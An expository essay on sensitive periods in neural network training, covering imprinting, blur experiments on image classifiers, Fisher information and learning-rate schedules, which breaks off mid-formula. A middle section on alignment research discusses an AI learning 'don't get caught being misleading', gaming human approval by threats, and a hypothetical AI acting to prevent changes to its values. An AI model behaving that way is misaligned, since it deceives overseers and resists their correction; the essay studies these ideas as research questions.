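# Sensitive periods in neural network training and the lasting influence of early signals

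## What a sensitive period is and how it is tested in a network

In developmental biology, a sensitive period is a limited time, usually early in an animal's life, when experience shapes the brain unusually strongly. The idea became famous through imprinting, in which a newly hatched duck or chicken forms a lasting bond with whatever it takes to be its parent. Computer scientists have borrowed the term "sensitive period" for artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. Researchers study whether examples shown to a network early in training have lasting effects that the same examples would not have had later.

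### Sensitive and critical periods

Knudsen (2004), in *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior*, reserves the term "critical period" for sensitive periods whose effects are irreversible. His example of a sensitive period that is not critical comes from barn owls. A young owl uses vision to calibrate a map in its midbrain that links sound cues to places. If experimenters distort the bird's hearing or vision at this age, it acquires a distorted map. As an adult, it can still acquire a normal map once its hearing and vision are normal again, but only if it lives in a sufficiently rich environment rather than an individual cage.

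If one of a kitten's eyes is kept closed during the first months after birth, that eye loses its connections to one layer of the visual cortex, while connections from the open eye spread. Reopening the eye after this period does not restore the usual pattern, so the period is critical.

If the experimenters had tried only cages, the owls' sensitive period would have looked critical too. Whether an effect appears permanent therefore depends on which remedies researchers have tried and for how long. Knudsen adds that lasting change tends to be greater than behaviour suggests, because circuits that stay flexible can compensate for altered lower-level circuits. Both cautions also apply to artificial neural networks.

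A sensitive period in a network is a stretch of training in which the data have a larger lasting effect than the same data would have at another time. The period is called critical if later training cannot undo the effect. Whether any network has a critical period in this strict sense is disputed, and experiments can't rule out that training for longer would undo the effect.

### How training works

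A network is a long chain of arithmetic in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers, the weights, and passes the results on to the next layer. These intermediate results are the network's activations. The weights usually start at random values. A training program then feeds in a small batch of examples, compares the network's outputs with the right answers and computes one number for the size of the error, the loss. For every weight it also computes the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness with which the loss would rise if the weight changed, and it moves the weight a little the other way. This procedure is gradient descent, and each step has the form

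$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla L_t(w_t)$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $L_t$ for the loss on that step's batch and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Image classifiers often train for a hundred epochs or more, while a large language model may meet most of its text only once.

The learning rate sets how far an example moves the weights. If the gradient is 2, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight by 0.2, and a rate of 0.001 moves it by 0.002. Practitioners seldom keep the rate constant. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) write in *Straight to Zero* that the rate for language models commonly rises briefly, then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. They argue that it should instead fall in a straight line to zero. The warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it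 only at the end. In all of these schedules, the large steps move the weights away from their random starting values, and the small final steps average out the noise of individual batches.

Language models are trained in stages, each starting from the weights the previous one left. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, mostly from the web. Many developers now add mid-training, which continues this prediction training on a smaller, more carefully selected mixture with extra mathematics and code. Fine-tuning then uses examples chosen for a particular task or style of answering. In reinforcement learning, the model, or an agent in a game or maze, acts and receives a numerical reward rather than a right answer to copy, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely.

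A small experiment makes it plausible that timing matters in training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a two-layer network to list the properties of animals and plants. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the example of a dog improved its answers about sparrows. Later, while it was learning to separate mammals from birds, the same example made those answers worse. Lee and colleagues also removed examples for short windows of training, and the removal had the largest effect when they had calculated that the example's influence would peak. This is a toy network, and an effect can vary over training without lasting.

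### Impairment, trace and attachment

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that early data impair later learning, so that a network ends up worse at its later task than it would have been without them. The second is that early data leave a measurable difference inside the network, whether or not it shows in behaviour. The third is that an early signal determines which cue the model relies on, or which goal it pursues, when several fit its training equally well.

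An invented example has the first two without the last. Suppose a network learns to tell apart photographs of two bird species, one brown with a forked tail and the other grey with a square tail. For the first twenty epochs, every photograph shows the bird head-on with its tail hidden, so only colour distinguishes the species. The network then trains on side views, in which colour and tail are both visible and always indicate the same species. A control network trains only on side views, and sees as many of them as the first network does.

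At the end, the first network names the species correctly in 92% of new side views, some of them dim or partly hidden, and the control in 96%, so the head-on pictures impaired later learning. They also left a trace, because the shade of the plumage is easier to recover from the first network's activations than from the control's. A researcher then edits the photographs to give brown birds square tails and grey birds forked ones. Both networks' answers match the tail in about 85 pictures out of 100. Although colour came first, the first network relies on it no more than the control does. A researcher who had looked only at the 92% could easily have concluded that the first network relied on colour more.

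### Four measurements

The gap in final performance is the usual evidence for impairment. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, give it an exact form. Two copies of a network differ only in the first phase of training: one trains on the target data, the other on something else. Both then follow the same second phase, made up mainly of target data. With $\ell$ for the error on the target data and $\theta(t)$ for the weights after $t$ steps, the gap is

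$$\Delta = \lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ \ell(\theta_{\text{other first}}(t)) - \ell(\theta_{\text{target first}}(t)) \right]$$

A positive value means that the early phase did harm that further training does not remove. Nobody can take the limit in practice, so Harwani and Zheng train until performance on the target data stops improving. If performance is still improving too slowly to notice, they can mistake slow recovery for permanent damage.

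Attachment has to be measured separately from performance. Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, trained a language model on the same problems written under two incompatible conventions, both correct, and varied only the order. Across twelve arrangements, the share of answers in one convention ranged from 0.04 to 0.87, while the sum of the accuracies under the two conventions stayed constant to within 9.7%. A benchmark that accepted only one convention would have recorded the shift between conventions as a loss of ability. The paper is a single-author preprint, and some of its other results did not replicate in a second model, but the point about scoring does not depend on them.

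Savings measure how much faster a network relearns something it had seemingly lost. If a network with early exposure needs $T_{\text{again}}$ steps to reach a set accuracy and one without it needs $T_{\text{new}}$, the saving is $1 - T_{\text{again}}/T_{\text{new}}$. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on German and then on French until they had lost their German. When retrained on German, these models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models previously trained only on French. Training on any earlier language could account for part of this saving, so the researchers also trained models on English and then French. The German-first models still needed 12.8% fewer steps than these. This is evidence that the models retained a trace of German in particular. There was no evidence that early German impaired their French,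 since they finished at 93.6% accuracy in French, compared with 93.7% for models trained on French throughout.

A linear probe tests for a trace without retraining the network. The researcher freezes the weights, records the activations $h$ that each input produces, and fits a simple classifier that labels each input by whether a weighted sum $a \cdot h + b$ is above or below zero. Because the classifier can do little computation of its own, success on inputs it was not fitted to indicates that the information was already in the activations in an accessible form. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a language model on six sets of facts about people with made-up names, one set after another. A probe could then distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. When all six sets were mixed together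 from the start, accuracy fell to 50%. Such a result shows that the network retains a trace of the training order, but not which of two conflicting facts would have more influence on its output.

The appropriate measure of attachment is a forced-choice test, which pits two cues or goals that agreed in training, or never appeared together, against each other. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, use it on agents that had been rewarded for reaching an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze. They place two objects in new mazes, run 100 episodes for each pair of objects, and record how often the agent reaches each one first. They also count the episodes in which it reaches neither within 200 moves, so that they don't mistake an agent that got lost for one without a preference. The test measures only an agent's current attachment.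 Attributing that attachment to early training requires running the same test on agents that skipped the early stage or went through the stages in reverse, because some shapes and colours are more salient than others regardless of the order.

### Dose, recency and learning rate

Even with the right measurement, a comparison between "early" and "late" data can pick up something other than order.

Dose is the amount of a given kind of data that a network has received. In Harwani and Zheng's language-model runs, the English-first models spend the first half of training on English and the second half mostly on English. The others spend the first half on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, so they receive roughly half as much English. Harwani and Zheng observe that each half was largely long enough for learning to level off. This makes dose a weaker explanation for the English-first models'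 lower English loss, but the extra English could still account for some of it. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, avoided this problem. They first trained image classifiers on blurred pictures, then gave every network the same 160 epochs of clean pictures.

The effect of which examples are used can also be mistaken for an effect of their order. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) describes a control that takes the examples an easy-to-hard ordering had used before reaching its best performance, shuffles them and retrains. The shuffled runs did better than training on randomly drawn data, so part of the gain came from the selection of examples, but the ordered runs did better still.

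Recency is harder to separate from order, because training has had the most time to overwrite the data that came first. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the signal their probes read followed recency more than first exposure. When they trained the model once more on one of the six sets, that set moved to the "most recent" end of the scale. The amount of training also mattered, since fifteen epochs on a set instead of five moved it further in the same direction. The usual way to control for recency is to end training with a long stage that is identical for every network. After 30 further epochs on all six sets mixed together, the probe still separated first from last at about 63%, so simple recency cannot account for all of the signal. Recency is also hard to reconcile with a deficit that does more damage early than late, because it would make later deficits more damaging.

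The learning rate works against recency. Take a network with a single weight $w$, and let each example pull the weight towards some value $x_t$, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - x_t)^2$. Gradient descent then replaces $w$ by $(1-\eta_t)w + \eta_t x_t$, and after $T$ steps the share of example $t$ in the final weight is

$$\eta_t \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_s)$$

The first factor is the learning rate when the example arrived, and the product is the fraction of its effect that remains after later training. At a constant rate of 0.1, the last example has a share of 0.1 and the one ten steps before it about 0.035, so recent data dominate. If the rate falls to zero, the last examples have almost no influence. Early data can then appear to have a special influence on a network only because they arrived when the learning rate was high. The model also suggests that the effect of early examples on a weight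 can persist if later examples produce no gradient for that weight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their 63%.

In full-sized training, the learning rate schedule can reverse a result about data order. The experiments in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) started from a language model with 630 million parameters (weights) that had trained on 200 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text. Training continued for another 21 billion tokens, a fixed share of which was mathematics. When the learning rate decayed throughout this continuation, mixing the mathematics into the web text earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. When the learning rate was constant, saving it for the end was the best of the same data schedules. The reversal held for all three amounts of mathematics and in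 a second type of model.

Holding the learning rate constant keeps early data from getting larger steps, but the comparison still isn't neutral because the most recent data gains influence. In Chen's experiments with eight orderings that alternated or mixed the two conventions, the final share of answers under one convention differed between orderings by at most 0.042 when the rate decayed, and by up to 0.222 when it stayed constant. Running the same comparison under both kinds of schedule is safer. Achille and colleagues did this with the blurred pictures and found that the sensitive period lasted longer at a constant rate but did not disappear.

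## The argument that a learner can fix on the wrong target early

Newly hatched ducks and chickens are the best-known example of a learner that fixes on a target early and sometimes fixes on the wrong one. A hatchling taken out of a dark incubator soon starts to move about and peep shrilly. If it then sees a conspicuous object, it turns towards it and stops peeping. With further exposure it becomes attached to the object, which is normally its mother but in a laboratory can be a flashing light. Biologists call this filial imprinting.

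A chick's preference depends on more than the first object it sees. Bateson (2017), in *Imprinting and Attachment*, writes that inexperienced chicks and ducklings respond to many objects, but to some much more strongly than to others. He describes an experiment with chicks trained on either a flashing, rotating light or a rotating stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken. When day-old chicks chose between the two, their preferences did not differ. By the second day the fowl had become more attractive, even to birds that had imprinted on the light. The chicks were drawn to the area around the head, and the heads of a stuffed duck and a small predator worked just as well. A researcher who had trained chicks only on the fowl could have attributed their preference to early exposure when it would have developed anyway.

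Experience, rather than an internal clock, ends the sensitive period. According to Bateson, the bird becomes familiar with whatever surrounds it, which may be its mother, other chicks or the walls of its cage. Once it can tell familiar things from strange ones, it avoids the strange ones and so forms no preference for them. The attachment therefore lasts partly because the bird avoids alternatives. Enforced contact can wear down this avoidance until the bird forms a new preference, and in such cases the period is sensitive rather than critical.

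### Alexander's argument

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a blog on science and AI, made a related argument about people in a 2023 essay on sexual fetishes, and developed it in *More Thoughts On Critical Windows*. Natural selection favours people who have children, but genes do not contain the concept of a suitable partner, because children learn such concepts from experience. Alexander suggests that genes instead make certain simple features attractive, such as smooth skin, and that the developing brain generalises from them. Some adults end up attracted mainly to something else with those features, such as latex, which is smoother than any skin. Alexander says his causal stories are speculation without evidence, meant only to show the kind of explanation he has in mind.

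Stripped of the human example, the argument has four premises:

- The learner has no direct access to the target, only to cues that usually accompany it.
- Something other than the target also matches the cues, and the learner meets it first.
- Early experiences change the learner more than later ones do.
- Once the learner has fixed on something, it reads later evidence in that light, so the evidence fails to correct it.

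Alexander calls the state in the last premise a "trapped prior". A prior is the expectation that someone brings to new evidence. His example is a cousin who was upset when a cherry tomato burst in his mouth as a very young child, and who still won't eat tomatoes in his thirties. Trapped priors can form at any age, as trauma shows, but Alexander uses the learning rate to explain why so many examples come from childhood. Children, like networks early in training, may make larger updates, which are more likely to produce a trapped prior. As adults, they then make updates too small to escape it.

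He concedes that this does not explain which events have lasting effects. As a child he once thought he would drown at a beach, yet he now likes beaches as much as anyone. Neither story tests the theory, because it is compatible with both a lasting dislike of tomatoes and a passing fear of the sea.

### Rewarded proxies

Alexander acknowledges that AI developers are better placed than natural selection. Selection shaped the genes but could not control what each child would experience, whereas developers choose the training data and can train a system on the intended target directly or describe it in words. He finds the human case more useful for what it suggests about generalisation, because people who receive similar cues arrive at different targets.

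In an essay in *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series on how rewards shape values, the AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects evolution as an analogy for AI training. He later applied the point to a favourite example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky argues that selection for finding nourishing food left people with a taste for ice cream, and that AI training could miss its target in the same way. Pope replies that nothing has misfired in the learner, because eating ice cream activates the brain's reward circuits, which makes a person more likely to eat it again. In his view, learners come to want what their training actually rewarded, so developers should avoid rewarding bad actions.

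Pope's argument deals with cases in which training plainly rewarded the wrong thing, but it leaves open which goal a learner will acquire when the rewards fit several. Suppose that every rewarded action brings an agent to a red ball. The rewards fit "go to red things" as well as "go to balls", and developers who meant balls have not rewarded any bad action. Pope allows for such cases, since he lists accidental correlations in the training data among the other ways an AI could come to behave badly. One commenter also objected that developers choose the reward rule but do not inspect every action it rewards.

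Pope is more optimistic about how models resolve the ambiguity. He cites research in which longer pretraining moved the language model RoBERTa from superficial shortcuts towards grammatical generalisations when it learned from a few ambiguous examples. If that pattern is general, early training on a broad range of text would help a model find the intended target.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works from theories of the brain, doubts that the intended target has such an advantage. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* he compares two lessons an AI might draw from human feedback, "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading". Both require the AI to represent what the other person believes. The second is more directly connected to the person's visible annoyance, so Byrnes expects the AI to learn it first. On this view, the AI can learn the wrong target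 first because it is more salient, as heads are to the chicks, even if nobody puts it first in the data. Changing the order of the examples might not alter that.

### Large early steps and trapped priors

A large early update does not by itself make an early lesson last, because the updates that follow may also be large enough to erase it. A small model of the tomato story shows what else it takes. Let $v$ be the learner's opinion of tomatoes and $x$ how good they would taste without any expectations. The taste that the learner experiences is a mixture, $kv + (1-k)x$, where $k$ is the weight of expectation and lies between 0 and 1. Each tasting moves the opinion a fraction $\eta_n$ of the way towards the experienced taste. The distance between opinion and truth then changes as follows:

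$$x - v_{n+1} = \left[1 - \eta_n(1-k)\right](x - v_n)$$

With a constant learning rate of 0.1 and no influence from expectation, less than 0.01% of the original distance remains after a hundred tastings. If expectation supplies nine tenths of the experience ($k = 0.9$), 37% remains. Recovery is then ten times slower, and it stops altogether only when $k = 1$.

A falling learning rate matters more. For small steps, the fraction of the error that remains is roughly $e^{-(1-k)S}$, where $S$ is the sum of the remaining learning rates. If $S$ is 5, an unprejudiced learner ($k = 0$) keeps about 0.7% of its error and one with $k = 0.9$ keeps about 61%. Alexander's two ideas therefore strengthen each other. A prior can persist after training and still be correctable, because raising the learning rate again would resume the recovery.

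The simplest way for a learner to keep an error is to avoid the evidence against it. A learner that never tastes another tomato never changes its opinion of tomatoes, whatever the values of $k$ and $\eta$. Lawrence Chan, who has written a critical appraisal of shard theory, gives a standard example from reinforcement learning. An agent keeps an estimate of the reward for each action, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and starts with estimates that are too low. Suppose the left door gives a reward of 1, the right door gives a reward of 10, and the agent initially estimates −1 for both. If it tries the left door first, that estimate rises above −1 and the agent never opens the right door. The agent is still plastic, and a few forced visits to the right door would change its choice.

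Byrnes describes a subtler version in people. He proposes that the brain learns to predict its own visceral reactions, such as a racing heart, and that the prediction can set off the reaction. If just thinking of a spider causes alarm, meeting a harmless one does too, so the brain gets no signal that its prediction was wrong. Thousands of encounters may then leave the fear unchanged, though carefully designed exposure therapy sometimes reduces it.

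None of these mechanisms carries over directly to an image classifier. The training program picks the images, so the classifier can't avoid any, and the labels used to compute the loss don't depend on the classifier's predictions. But one cue can still interfere with learning another: if the classifier already gets the right answers from the first, the error is small, and so are the gradients for learning the second. Researchers have studied this form of competition in classifiers given two equally predictive cues. A reinforcement-learning agent is more like the chick, because its actions determine what it experiences next.

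Achille and colleagues still found a sensitive period for blurred pictures when they held the learning rate constant, so the size of early steps doesn't fully explain sensitive periods either, at least for impairment.

### Stopping updates or continuing them

Byrnes argues that continued training, which might correct an early mistake, brings a danger of its own. He considers a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work, and assumes it is built on principles similar to the brain's. One of its learning processes updates beliefs, as when a person hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. Another updates desires based on reward, as when a person tries a new activity and enjoys it.

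The longer the second process runs, the more closely the system's desires match the reward function, including the function's mistakes. If human approval counts towards the reward, a capable system could learn to get approval by threatening people, which researchers call specification gaming. Stopping the updates early would limit this, but the system would keep the desires it had by then. Those could depend on what it encountered earlier and later in training, its built-in biases and the random numbers that set its initial weights.

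Byrnes regards this dependence on the path as the smaller problem with stopping early. He worries more that a concept such as "human flourishing", once installed as a goal, would generalize in unforeseen ways to situations unlike any in training. He also thinks that switching off all updates at a fixed time is too crude, because the wrong goal may be present from the first update. A more selective scheme might do better, and he suggests that human compassion works like one, because people learn it from others who are physically present and do not unlearn it when those others are absent. This is a hypothesis about the brain, and he offers no finished design for a machine.

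### Early values in shard theory

Alex Turner has proposed deliberately using the persistence of early goals. He and Pope developed shard theory, in which a value is a "shard", an influence on decisions that past rewards build up and certain contexts activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who feels rewarded when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and the person is later inclined to do the same in similar situations.

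In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner imagines training an AI to care about diamonds, a target he chose because it is simpler than human values. The AI first learns about the world from a large body of data, so it already has a concept of diamonds when the rewards begin. Trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other objects put in their place, so that it doesn't learn to seek gems or shiny things in general. After that, every task, such as a chess game or a maze, ends near a diamond and with a reward.

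Turner expects the early shard to keep its position for two reasons. While the AI is still simple, the diamond concept already leads it to reward, so little training error is left to strengthen rival concepts, which Turner says the diamond concept "gradient starves". Later, the AI can reason about its own training. If it mainly wants diamonds by then, it will foresee that a change in its values would lead to fewer diamonds, and it will act to prevent the change.

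The proposal therefore relies on the trainers separating diamonds from their look-alikes at the start, as well as on order. If they failed to, both mechanisms would protect the wrong target just as well. Turner presents the plan as a plausible story with invented details, and he leaves open whether the diamond concept would form, whether a shard would attach to it and whether that shard would survive as the AI came to understand itself.

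Nate Soares, another safety researcher, expects the plan to fail at several of these points. He thinks the AI would learn to pursue a collection of things that correlate with diamonds, such as glittering objects or being near a diamond, rather than one clean goal. The harder tasks that make it intelligent would also reward goals unrelated to diamonds, such as understanding the world. When the AI later resolved the conflicts among its goals, the outcome would be hard to predict, and the strongest early inclination would not necessarily prevail. Turner agrees that proxy goals are one of his main worries, but considers the problem surmountable. He expects such goals to exist alongside a diamond goal, which would influence how the AI resolved the conflicts among them.

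Chan's objection is more directly about order. He accepts that early experience can affect final values, but expects broader training to weaken many early proxies. As the range of tasks grows, fewer accidental features remain perfectly correlated with reward, and training selects against agents that pursue the imperfect ones. Turner would have to answer that an established shard leaves too little error for this selection to act on. That can hold only while the early goal keeps earning nearly all the available reward. Once the tasks separate the proxy from the reward, an agent that pursues the proxy loses reward, and training has an error to correct as long as the agent still encounters those tasks.

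### Predictions that experiments can check

The dispute leads to three predictions about artificial learners. The simplest is that swapping the order of training changes the choice. One group of agents trains on goal A and then on goal B, while another trains on B and then on A, with equal amounts of each and an identical final stage. In a forced-choice test, let $p_{AB}$ be the share of trials in which the A-first agents choose A, and $p_{BA}$ the share in which the B-first agents do. The effect of order is

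$$O = p_{AB} - p_{BA}$$

A positive value means the earlier goal has more influence, as Alexander's argument requires, and a negative value means the more recent one does. If the test is precise enough to detect a difference, a value near zero would count against the argument as applied to that kind of learner.

The effect should also persist through later training on data that separate the cues. After the first test, both groups train on tasks in which A and B conflict and only B earns a reward. If the A-first agents switch to B but take longer, early training has only slowed them down. If they still choose A after the B-first agents have settled on B and both groups have stopped changing, the attachment looks like a trapped prior. If the agents choose their own actions, this stage is worth repeating with forced visits to both goals. If the attachment disappears only under forced visits,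 it had lasted because the agents avoided the alternative, as the imprinted birds did.

The remaining prediction is that salience can beat order. Averaging the two shares cancels a symmetrical effect of order, so the general advantage of A is

$$B_A = \frac{p_{AB} + p_{BA}}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Brown and Young's maze agents train on one goal and then another, which allows this comparison for shapes and colours. Suppose that agents trained on A first choose A in 90% of trials, and agents trained on B first choose A in 70%. A researcher who tested only the first group might attribute the whole preference to early training. Testing both groups would show that training order changes the rate by 20 percentage points, but that agents prefer A even when they train on B first. Averaged across the two groups, they choose A in 80% of trials, 30 points above an even split.

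## Image classifiers first trained on blurred pictures

Some children are born with a cataract, a clouding of the lens that blurs vision. A surgeon can remove it, but how well the eye recovers depends on how early the cataract formed and how long it stayed. Achille and colleagues imitated this condition in an image classifier by blurring the pictures used early in its training. In the 2019 version of their paper, they conclude that critical periods can arise in any learning system, not only in brains.

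### The blur experiment

Achille and colleagues trained a network to sort the pictures in CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, each 32 × 32 pixels. For the first $t_0$ epochs, they shrank every training picture to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which kept the rough shapes and colours but removed the fine detail. They then trained the network for another 160 epochs on the clear pictures and measured its error on clear test pictures.

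Blur that lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs caused severe and lasting harm, raising the error to as much as three times that of a network that had never seen blur. In a 2018 manuscript of the paper, which says the later training on clear pictures lasted 300 epochs, the error rose from about 6.4% without blur to more than 18% after 140 epochs of blur.

A longer period of blur also exposes the network to more blurred pictures, so this experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the amount of blur. In a second experiment, the researchers always blurred the pictures for 40 epochs and varied only when the blur began. The final error was highest when the blur began around epoch 30, in the middle of the phase when accuracy normally improves fastest. Blur that began after accuracy had levelled off did little or no harm.

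### Flipped pictures, shuffled labels and noise

Achille and colleagues tested whether the blur did harm simply because the data changed partway through training. They turned the early pictures upside down instead of blurring them, and the network returned to its normal accuracy once the pictures were upright, however late that happened. An upside-down cat has the same kinds of edges and textures as an upright one, so the early layers probably needed little change. Shuffling the class names, so that every cat might be labeled "truck", also had no lasting effect. Shuffled names mainly affect the last layer, which turns features into labels.

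The researchers also replaced each early picture with a fixed pattern of random noise, so that the network had to memorise which label belonged to which pattern. This did less damage than blur, although the sensitive period lasted longer. If the damage from blur came from a lack of information, noise should have done more, because it contains nothing about cats or trucks. Achille and colleagues' explanation is that a network trained on blurred pictures wrongly learns that images have no fine structure.

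The type of network mattered less than the type of fault. Most of the experiments used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, but a network without such filters also had a sensitive period for blur when it learned to read handwritten digits. ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that carry gradients easily to the early layers, had one too. Its sensitive period is evidence against the suggestion that the early layers failed to recover because gradients no longer reached them. Late in training, the gradients in the first layers were also, if anything, larger with blur than without it.

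Training first on blurred pictures did more damage to networks with more layers. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) later studied much simpler networks and traced their critical periods to competition between pathways.

The training procedure was another possible cause of the sensitive period. In the main experiments the learning rate started at 0.05 and fell by 3% every epoch, but this decline can't be the only cause, because the period persisted at a constant rate of 0.001. It also appeared with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. The procedure still affects when the period ends. In *epoch wise critical periods and singular learning theory*, an informal replication, halving the batch size from 128 pictures to 64 moved the bend in the error curve from between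 epochs 80 and 100 to between epochs 120 and 160. Halving the batch size doubles the steps per epoch, so the period lasted about three times as many steps, which means it doesn't end after a fixed number of steps. The author attributes the change to the extra randomness of small batches, which may keep the network from settling.

### Fisher information

To find out what had changed inside the networks, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly the outputs depended on the weights. For a picture $x$, a classifier with weights $w$ gives each label $y$ a probability $p_w(y|x)$. If a small change $\delta w$ in the weights alters these probabilities a lot, the network depends heavily on the weights that changed. The usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical. For small changes, its average over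 pictures is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_w \,\|\, p_{w+\delta w}\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta w^{\top} F\, \delta w$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. It has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it far too large to compute in full, so researchers commonly use its trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal:

$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y|x)} \left\| \nabla_w \log p_w(y|x) \right\|^2$$

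To estimate the trace, a program takes a picture, samples a label from the network's predicted probabilities instead of using the correct one, and computes the gradient of the sampled label's log-probability. It then averages the squared length of this gradient over many pictures.

During training on clear pictures, the trace rose steeply in the first epochs, then fell and levelled off. Achille and colleagues describe the rise as a phase in which the network takes in information and forms strong connections, and the fall as one in which it discards unnecessary information. The trace peaked at about the time when temporary blur did the most lasting damage. They infer that the network can no longer reorganise the strong connections once they have formed, and they call this a loss of "information plasticity".

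Some of the fall in Fisher information in a large network may reflect growing confidence rather than connections that have disappeared or become fixed. Consider a classifier with one weight and two labels, in which the first label has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-wx})$. Its Fisher information is $p(1-p)x^2$, which equals $0.25x^2$ when the classifier is undecided, at $p = 0.5$, and about $0.01x^2$ at $p = 0.99$, some 25 times less. Yet the classifier still depends entirely on that weight, because setting it to zero would make both labels equally likely for every input.

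The results for separate layers are more informative. Achille and colleagues estimated them by adding random noise to the weights and finding how much noise each weight tolerates. If $H_{ii}$ is the curvature of the loss along weight $i$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method favours noise, the best noise variance is

$$\Sigma_{ii} = \frac{\beta}{H_{ii}}$$

A weight that tolerates little noise matters a lot to the output. In networks trained only on clear pictures, most of the information was in the middle layers, which respond to patches of moderate size. Blur moved it to the top layer, which combines information from the whole picture. The middle layers recovered their share only if the blur ended early. Noise shifted information towards the lower layers, which may explain why networks recovered from it more easily.

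Early blur visibly affects the filters in the first layer. Networks trained on clear pictures develop some filters that respond to fine detail. Networks trained on blurred pictures for too long had only smooth filters, and they did not develop fine-detail filters when training switched to clear pictures.

### Correlation with sensitivity

That the Fisher trace and the sensitivity to blur peak together does not show that one causes the other. To compare them, Achille and colleagues fitted the curve

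$$F(t) = a\, e^{c S_k(t)} + b$$

where $F(t)$ is the trace at epoch $t$ and $S_k(t)$ is the extra final error from $k$ epochs of blur that begin at $t$. With three adjustable numbers, the formula can fit many pairs of quantities that rise and fall together. Anything else that peaks during the rapid phase of learning would be a candidate as well.

In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) point out that Achille and other researchers had suggested, but not directly tested, that early curvature plays a causal role. Their experiments show how a third factor, the learning rate, could affect both the Fisher trace, which approximates curvature, and final accuracy. When they trained classifiers at learning rates 10 to 30 times below the best one, the trace became very large early in training, and test accuracy was up to 9 percentage points lower.

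The researchers then added a penalty to the loss to keep the trace small. Without the penalty, a small convolutional network reached 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the best learning rate and 71.3% at the low one. With the penalty, it reached 79.7% at the low rate. The penalty closed the gap only if it started early in training.

This is causal evidence that a large early trace goes with worse learning from ordinary pictures, though the penalty also changes the gradients in other ways. For the blur experiment, a researcher would instead have to move or flatten the peak in the trace and then check whether the epochs most sensitive to blur moved with it.

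### Restarting the learning rate

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with ResNet-18 and found the same pattern, with accuracies about one percentage point lower than in the original. He then changed only the learning rate, resetting it to its initial value when the blur ended and letting it fall again from there. The resulting network was almost as accurate as one trained on clear pictures from the start.

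The arithmetic of the schedule makes the result less surprising. The rate starts at 0.1, and each epoch multiplies it by 0.97, whether the pictures are blurred or clear:

$$\eta_t = 0.1 \times 0.97^t$$

The learning rate is therefore about 0.016 after 60 epochs and 0.0014 after 140. All the networks train on clear pictures for 160 epochs, but those that spent longer on blurred pictures take much smaller steps during that phase. The sum of the learning rates over the clear phase gives a rough idea of how far training can still move the weights.

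| Epochs of blur | Learning rate when the clear pictures begin | Sum of learning rates over 160 clear epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 3.31 |
| 20 | 0.054 | 1.80 |
| 40 | 0.030 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 0.016 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.0048 | 0.16 |
| 140 | 0.0014 | 0.05 |

After 140 epochs of blur, the sum of the learning rates over the clear phase is about 1/71 of the control's. Because the rate keeps falling, training for 300 clear epochs instead of 160 adds less than 1% to this sum. The longer clear phase in the 2018 manuscript was therefore hardly a stronger test of whether the effect of blur is permanent.

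Pawlak also tried restarting at other learning rates, and higher rates led to better recovery. When the blur had lasted only 20 or 40 epochs, restarting at 0.001 led to worse recovery than keeping the original schedule, which would still have been at 0.054 or 0.030.

A falling rate might even account for the peak around epoch 30. In a model with a single weight, which blurred pictures pull one way and clear pictures the other, the shift that remains from a window of blur is roughly

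$$\left(1 - e^{-cA}\right) e^{-cB}$$

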